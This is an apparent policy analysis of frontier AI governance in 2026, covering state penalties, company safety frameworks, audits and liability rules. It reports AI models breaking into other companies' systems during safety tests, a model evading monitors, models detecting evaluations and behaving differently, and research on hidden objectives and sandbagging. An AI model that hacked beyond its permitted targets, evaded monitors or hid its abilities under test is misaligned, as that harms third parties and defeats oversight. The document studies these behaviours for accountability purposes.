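The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for New York's law to apply, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

Safety work costs far more than $1 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, $1 million would cover all 150 for about five days. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, so $1 million would pay for monitoring about $5 million of computing.

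If the fine were the only consequence, a developer that expected regulators to catch half of its violations would have a reason to comply only when compliance cost less than $500,000. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

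The American fines may still have some effect, because a violation can also bring bad publicity, an investigation and evidence for a lawsuit. The fines could be large enough to make a company publish a missing report, which costs little, but they are much too small to make it delay a valuable model.

### Checking promises against conduct

Checking what a framework contains is easier than checking whether the company follows it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the features of each company's policy. Twelve policies had provisions on accountability and on updates, nine covered how often to run tests, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A company's policy can have all of these features even if the company runs its tests poorly.

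One of the few reviews of adherence is Anthropic's review of its own first year. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to the policy, lists four shortcomings from that period:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without first changing the policy.
- Some tests left out basic methods of getting the best performance from a model.
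- Tests in one area were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the danger threshold.

The last two of these four lapses matter most, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It responded partly by improving how it tracked compliance and partly by loosening the rules, such as by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests, but a company that can change its rules after breaking them is under less pressure to follow them.

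Anthropic now plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that a report is missing but might not check whether a completed report is correct.

The disputes about OpenAI show that a framework's wording affects what outsiders can prove. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one rule is interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues more generally that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

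The complaint that OpenAI published no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra concerns a clearer rule, but the omission matters more for some risks than others. For hacking, OpenAI defines the top tier of its legal framework in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, and it publicly rated Astra as Critical, so anyone could work out the tier. For loss of control, the second of three tiers describes a model that can reliably evade monitoring and do the work of a human expert. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. Whether that is close enough to the second tier's definition is a matter of judgment, and a published tier would have shown what OpenAI had decided.

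### Looser and tighter commitments

The largest change to a framework came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't unconditionally promise to meet the recommendations.

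Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful ones would then set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. The argument might be right, but it would excuse the company from its old promise when that promise would have been hardest to keep. Outsiders would also find the argument hard to check, because it depends on Anthropic's estimate of what its rivals would do.

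The February rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Without a request from the trust, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report omits information that outside researchers would need to assess the risk. Overall, Anthropic weakened its commitment about results and added duties to explain itself.

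Google, by contrast, mainly tightened its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes how, in the April 2026 version, Google began tracking some risks at lower levels of model ability and raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse. However, the security level is only a recommendation, and Google allows itself to accept a lower one if it judges the protection adequate.

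### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a framework can slow a company down. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It did this before it had firm proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, and even though Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

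OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by people defending computer systems.

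The framework was only partly responsible for OpenAI's slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it: the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the incident, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Only the framework gave the company an agreed point at which Astra's abilities called for stricter controls, but it might have responded to the same test results with less caution if the incident hadn't happened.

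The final decision also depended on OpenAI's own judgment. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden hacking requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards that can catch those requests, and it concluded that together they reduced the risk enough. But the framework sets no maximum failure rate that an outsider could compare with the 8.5%. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, objects that the company both defined the Critical threshold and assessed its own model against it.

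Developers sometimes hold back a model even when no rule requires it. The Civitas Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld general access to powerful hacking tools earlier in 2026. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so it probably had other reasons for caution, such as concern about harm or its reputation.

### Break-ins during safety tests

The test incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the frameworks. Developers had planned mainly for the danger of releasing a model, but in the incidents, models caused harm during safety testing.

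Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test that Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's incidents, ran. Meta also blamed a faulty setup that left the model connected to the internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

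Existing safeguards might have prevented several of the break-ins. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released models would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Both conclusions come from the companies' own checks after the fact. But testers had turned such safeguards off to find out what the models could do, so the protection was missing when the models were most likely to attack something.

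Under their frameworks, the companies had little reason to notice this. OpenAI rated no model Critical until Astra, so the rule requiring safeguards during development did not yet apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's threshold for misbehaving AI is sabotage that would raise the odds of a global catastrophe, which is far more serious than a break-in at one company. Both companies monitored some of their internal work, but Anthropic admits it overlooked tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

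Anthropic's pre-release tests also failed to reveal how its models would behave. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. In July it described the incidents as mostly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly referred to its surroundings as a simulation. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued their task recklessly. An investigator who examined only the broken procedure would have fixed the internet connection but missed the problem with the models.

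One of the incidents also shows the role of luck. An experimental Claude model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. Judged by what happened, it behaved better than the models that carried on. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been lucky. Developers can come close to replaying a model's decision many times to see how often it goes wrong, which courts can't do with a surgeon's decision. The share of runs that end badly is a more informative intermediate outcome than the result of any single run.

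Developers can be held accountable for outcomes only if someone notices them. Anthropic began looking for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found four incidents, one of which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. A later search of roughly 481 million records of Claude's activity found no others as serious. A broader duty to report incidents might help, more by prompting other companies to check their own records than by punishing the company that reports.

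The companies changed their procedures quickly. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners and asked the partners to accept new rules before resuming. Tests must now run without internet access by default, and partners must confirm this each time, tell the model which targets are allowed, and monitor it while it works. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and required monitoring of more of its training and tests. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

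Newer models also did better in simulations of the incidents. In Anthropic's version, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30%. In OpenAI's version, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the companies designed the tests after learning what had gone wrong, so the results may not predict the next failure. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes a good test result harder to interpret.

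Outcomes therefore revealed a risk that the companies had neglected despite their safety frameworks. But the organisations that the models attacked were harmed in the process, and if the first serious failure had been a catastrophe, learning from it would have been of little use. The incidents also give no clear reason to think that a government would have foreseen the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with expert testers, found that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken harmful, unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access.

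### The testimony of insiders

Employees can see whether a company takes its framework seriously when no outsiders are watching. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

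Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because the job involved comparing what OpenAI published with what it did, and because insiders who publicly criticize the company that pays them put their income at risk. But people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff, and calling a culture broken does not identify a rule that the company violated.

OpenAI's reply is partly true, since the company did slow down in August. But that doesn't refute Robinson, because a company with a poor safety culture could still slow down after a public embarrassment. Specific admissions are more useful than either side's general claim. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic had a reason to hide this, and the admission describes a failure that an auditor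 could look for.

Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Such channels work best when a framework is specific. An employee can easily report that a required test didn't take place, but will find it harder to show that leaders accepted too much risk.

### Trust but verify

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, says that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is a way to learn more in the meantime. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California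 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so its sympathetic view of the companies' expertise is perhaps unsurprising. Its argument is still good, because a detailed rule written in 2025 would probably have focused on model releases, as the companies did, and would have been harder to change after the break-ins.

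The main objection is that a company writing its own standard can choose one it would have met anyway. It can also leave out a risk, use vague language or change the standard when it becomes inconvenient. Verifying that the company met its standard doesn't establish that the standard was adequate. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It expects developers to disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

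Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers keep writing frameworks but be required to make them meet federal standards, with government examinations to check compliance. This would make it harder for a company to set itself an easy test, while leaving it some choice of method. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues instead that mandatory government vetting of models would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. Lyons wrote it in May, before the break-ins became public. The break-ins strengthen the case for some outside check, though not necessarily for government approval of every model.

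So far, governments have trusted developers' safety claims more than they have verified them. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Until then, state officials can spot a missing report or risk tier, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a developer's tests were any good.

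## Third-party audits of AI developers

An outside auditor with enough access could find out things that state officials mostly can't, such as whether a developer's tests were any good. But "audit" can mean three different jobs, and a company that passes one kind could fail another.

### What an auditor can examine

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor checking compliance would ask whether OpenAI installed every safeguard its own rules required for the model. An auditor checking adequacy would ask whether those rules are good enough, such as whether a model skilled at hacking should need the extra safeguards even if it can't work alone for long. An auditor testing the model would try to make it hack something.

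Audits of compliance and adequacy examine process, while tests of the model measure an intermediate outcome. Compliance is usually the easiest to judge, because the company has written down the standard. To judge adequacy, an auditor needs a standard other than the company's own, and experts don't agree on one. Tests produce results that another team can try to repeat, but they cover only the dangers someone thought to test for.

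### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on safety. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A committee of independent board members would oversee these measures.

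The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

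The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and will set those standards themselves. An auditor who only checks that controls work as intended is checking compliance, and could approve a system that monitors the wrong thing. Before the 2026 break-ins, for example, Anthropic monitored some of its internal work but overlooked its safety tests.

Each company chooses its auditor, and nothing announced so far prevents it from paying the auditor too. The published commitments don't specify how much the auditor may see, and they don't require the company to publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest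 risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the accord does leave both loopholes open.

If an auditor finds a serious problem, the report goes to the board committee and the company is expected to fix it. The government announced no way to enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The federal task force that oversees the accord has since told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it.

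The main argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep their promises, they will have auditors about three months after signing and a year before any state requires them. The signatories also left room for legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Early audits could show legislators what access auditors need, but only if someone outside the companies learns what happened in them.

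### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

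The developer still hires the auditor. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor can have no financial tie to the developer beyond the fee, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs.

Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assesses its internal controls, lists any material failures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These details come from *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley.

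The audit mainly checks compliance, because the law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It only partly covers whether those frameworks are adequate. For example, a framework must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. An auditor could recommend a stricter threshold but would have trouble calling a lax one a violation. The auditor's listed duties don't include testing the models, although a framework must provide for outside evaluators.

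A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue. Cooley warns that audit findings could still become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to their audits. This is ordinary legal advice, but it suggests that a company might protect itself by putting as little as possible in writing where an auditor could read it. Legislators could give audited companies some legal protection, but that would weaken liability.

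### What outside reviewers have found

No company has yet had an audit under either scheme, but outside reviewers have tried parts of an auditor's work. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used only public documents to judge the adequacy of 12 companies' frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. But a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does, and other experts might have chosen different criteria.

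A reviewer with inside information can ask harder questions. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act against its wishes in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and invited METR to review the argument. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. This was useful because people who read only the report might have accepted its weaker arguments along with the stronger ones. A review of a written argument still relies on the company's account of the facts unless the reviewer can check them.

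METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, also in 2025, combined testing with questions to the company. METR had access to the model before its release and could read its written reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, and judged that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging an AI company. That judgment depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about matters METR couldn't test. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of bias. But OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's write-up before publication, so METR couldn't guarantee to readers that it would have reported unfavorable findings.

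None of these reviews shows how often an auditor would miss a real problem, because nobody knew the right answer in advance. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) planted a problem themselves. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams who didn't know the goal had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) succeeded. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

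One failure by one team is weak evidence about the value of access, and the planted goal had left traces in the training data that a real one might not leave. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) had a less encouraging result. One team trained some of five models to hide their abilities during tests, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training the models a little further on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor with only a customer's access to a model can't use this method.

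Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their audits can support, and they define four assurance levels. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange. The highest involves continuous checking that could detect deliberate deception by the company and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. They suggest the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Stating the level would address Desai's worry that customers might mistake a narrow review for a general endorsement.

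Access to the organisation can matter as much as access to the model. Duball describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Testing a model would not have revealed the staff's concerns or the pressure from executives, but an auditor who could read the emails or interview staff in private might have learned of them.

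### Models that suspect a test

A model that passes every test may still behave differently in ordinary use, even if the auditor had full access, because models often detect when someone may be testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

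AI models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) altered how aware models were of being evaluated. Raising this awareness reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and lowering it increased them.

An audit may provide much weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect tests. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If the tests are representative, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model classifies 960 of the runs as likely tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 40 are informative. With 40 clean runs, the auditor can rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7% at the same confidence level.

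That case is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. But the auditor has to find out which, usually by reading the model's written reasoning. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. An auditor may therefore find fewer signs of suspicion in a future model without knowing whether the model is less suspicious or just writes less down.

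Tests of ability have a related weakness. A model can hide an ability, so a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A high score is more trustworthy because an ability is hard to fake.

A model that suspects it is being tested has every reason to behave well, so an auditor learns something important when it misbehaves anyway. This is the best argument against giving up on testing. Claude Mythos 5 usually failed in Anthropic's simulation of its 2026 incidents, and a compliance auditor reading the company's framework would have found no sign of this. Auditors can also make their tests harder to recognise by building them from records of ordinary use. It seems sensible to treat a failed test as a strong reason for delay and a passed one as weak evidence of safety, although most developers would like an audit certificate to mean more.

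### How the new audits compare with Gujarat's

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which a new audit system greatly reduced false reports about factories' pollution. The White House accord and the Illinois law have few of that system's features.

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The company | The company |
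| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | No rule announced | The company, whatever the result |
| Who repeats the work | Engineers re-check 20% of readings | Nobody | Nobody, as a routine |
| Standard | Legal limits on pollution | The company's own controls | The law and the company's framework |
| Who gets the report | The plant and the regulator | The board committee | State officials, and the public in part |
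| Penalty for a bad result | Likely only for the worst polluters | None | Fines, if the attorney general sues |

Unlike Gujarat, Illinois requires developers to publish part of the audit report. Customers, journalists and rival auditors can then look for gaps, although the developer prepares the redacted version. Illinois also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most direct incentive to lie. But auditors under Gujarat's old rules lied even without such fees, because a plant could hire a different auditor the next time, as a developer in Illinois still can.

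Re-checking audits, as is done in financial auditing, looks more practical than assigning auditors at random, because so few auditors are qualified. The state could hire a second team to repeat a sample of the first auditor's work, such as its interviews about one model release or its check of one safeguard. This would cost far more than measuring soot from a chimney, but there are only a handful of developers to cover.

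### What auditors should answer for

Re-checking works because it holds auditors accountable. Like developers, auditors could be held accountable for process, meaning whether they followed a standard, or for outcomes, meaning whether they were right.

Illinois mostly holds auditors to a professional standard. They must have suitable expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Cooley. That protects a careful auditor whose client later has an accident through bad luck. But accountants spent decades developing such standards, and nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for judging catastrophic risk from AI. An auditor could follow the accepted steps for reviewing a company's paperwork and learn very little about its models. Desai notes that understanding attacks on AI systems and auditing a company's controls take different skills, and that neither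 is enough for the whole job.

Holding auditors accountable for disasters would give them a reason to look beyond the checklist, but a clean record would be weak evidence that an auditor was careful, just as it is for developers. An auditor who approved six developers a year without examining them would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, even if each developer had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing one. If a catastrophe happened, outcome bias could lead people to blame a careful auditor almost as much as a careless one. Auditors who feared this might refuse to approve anything, or hedge every report so heavily that nobody could use it.

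Measuring intermediate outcomes could avoid this problem. The hidden-goal experiment suggests planting known faults and counting how many an auditor finds. If a careful auditor finds 80% of such faults and a careless one finds 30%, then with ten planted faults and a pass mark of six, the careful auditor has a 97% chance of passing and the careless one has a 5% chance. A regulator would learn more from one such exercise than from a decade without a catastrophe, provided that the planted faults resemble real ones.

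Auditors could also predict how often users will get past a new safeguard, and a regulator could score their predictions the way forecasters were scored in the IARPA tournament. This would reward auditors for accurately predicting ordinary failures that happen often enough to count, and would discourage them from approving everything or raising alarms about everything.

Neither method can establish whether a framework is adequate to prevent something that has never happened. Auditors who make that judgment can be held accountable only for their reasoning. They can publish what they examined, what the company refused to show them and why they reached their conclusion, so that other experts can challenge it before the model is released.

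## Liability rules for harm caused by AI systems

If frameworks and audits fail to stop someone from using a model to do serious damage, the victims may sue. Whether the developer has to pay depends on the liability rule and, under some rules, on how careful it was beforehand.

Suppose an intruder uses an AI model to break into a hospital chain's network and shut it down for a month. Delayed treatment causes $500 million of harm to patients, and lost income and rebuilding cost the chain another $1.5 billion. Police never find the intruder. The model's developer can afford the full $2 billion, and it had followed its published safety framework throughout.

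### One attack under four rules

| Rule | What decides the case | Effect of having followed the framework | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the developer took reasonable care, and whether more care would have prevented the harm | Helpful but not conclusive | Nothing if it was careful, up to $2 billion if not |
| Product liability | Whether the model was a defective product, and whether the defect caused the harm | Helpful but not conclusive | Nothing if the model had no defect, up to $2 billion if it did |
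| Strict liability | Whether the model caused the harm | None | Probably $2 billion |
| Safe harbour | Whether the developer followed the required process | Decisive | Nothing |

Victims can win a negligence case only if they suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates. The patients' injuries qualify, but the chain's lost income might not. Choi explains that American courts often dismiss claims for financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In a state that applies this limit strictly, the developer would owe at most $500 million.

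The victims must also identify something the developer should have done differently. Suppose extra monitoring would have cost $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%. It would have prevented $80 million of expected harm each year (4% of $2 billion), so by Learned Hand's formula the developer should have paid for it, even if its framework didn't require it. If the monitoring had only cut the chance from 2% to 1%, the benefit would have been $20 million, and leaving it out would have been reasonable. Nobody can measure these chances well, so the verdict may depend on which expert the jury believes.

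The developer could reply that the intruder would have succeeded anyway with another company's model. It could also blame the intruder alone, since courts often excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think many courts would reject this second argument because AI companies themselves warn of misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, so results could differ between states.

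A jury that finds the developer careless may have to divide the fault. Suppose it blames the intruder for 50% of the chain's $1.5 billion loss, the developer for 30%, and the chain, which had put off security updates, for 20%. If each party pays only its own share, the developer owes the chain $450 million, and the chain bears the rest because it can't collect from the intruder. Under joint and several liability, the developer could owe $1.2 billion, everything except the chain's share.

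Product liability shifts attention from the developer's conduct to the model. Victims first have to persuade the court that a model is a product, which American law hasn't settled. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product claim go ahead over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. Victims must then show a defect, such as safeguards that were too easy to get around. Courts usually judge a design by whether it was reasonable, which makes product liability closer to negligence than it sounds.

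Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add new activities and usually don't apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. The issue of control may be a smaller obstacle for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for one that anyone can download.

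A legislature could remove the doubt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any event that kills at least 100 people, causes at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The hospital shutdown would probably meet the infrastructure test. The victims would still have to connect the attack to the model, and with the intruder missing, the best evidence might be the developer's own logs.

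The Illinois bill that would have protected developers who publish and follow a safety protocol is an example of a safe harbour. Under a rule like that, the developer in this case would pay nothing unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, because it had followed its own protocol. The patients and the hospital chain would bear the whole loss, even if a cheap safeguard that the protocol didn't mention would have stopped the attack.

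### A framework can help either side in court

In the negligence case, the developer would show the jury its framework, its test results and the record of who approved the release. Choi writes that complying with safety standards can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not automatically prove it, because a whole industry's precautions may be too weak. A jury might also give a developer less credit for meeting a standard that the developer wrote itself.

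The victims would use the same framework to show that the developer knew its model could help hackers. They would have a stronger case if the developer had broken the framework. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so victims could argue that a developer that broke its framework violated a safety statute. It is unclear whether courts will agree.

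A regulator can act on a broken promise even if nobody was hurt. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something important to them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can order the company to change and seek penalties if the company disobeys. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September that both this power and state tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, could be a basis for holding AI companies accountable.

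CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

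Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

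OpenAI's reply is about its precautions, while much of the states' case is about what happened to users. Evidence of good precautions would help the company show that it was careful, but would be a weaker defence against the charge that it misled people. A company can work hard on safety and still exaggerate how safe its product is.

Lawsuits of this kind also give developers a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. In the hospital case, an internal memo warning that the safeguards were weak could decide the verdict, so a cautious lawyer might not want anyone to write it.

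A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, partly addresses this problem. Developers would have to keep records of their tests and incidents for at least six years after release, and a court could assume that missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The court would also consider whether the testing was broad and independent enough. These rules would penalise a developer for ignoring a well-known danger, but they would give developers little reason to look for dangers outsiders have never thought of.

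### Negligence and the people who build models

Despite this worry, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing frontier developers. One model can work as a programmer, a customer service agent and a research assistant, and negligence is general enough to cover all these uses. Product liability may not apply to a model that a company has only used internally, such as the ones that broke into other organisations during the 2026 safety tests.

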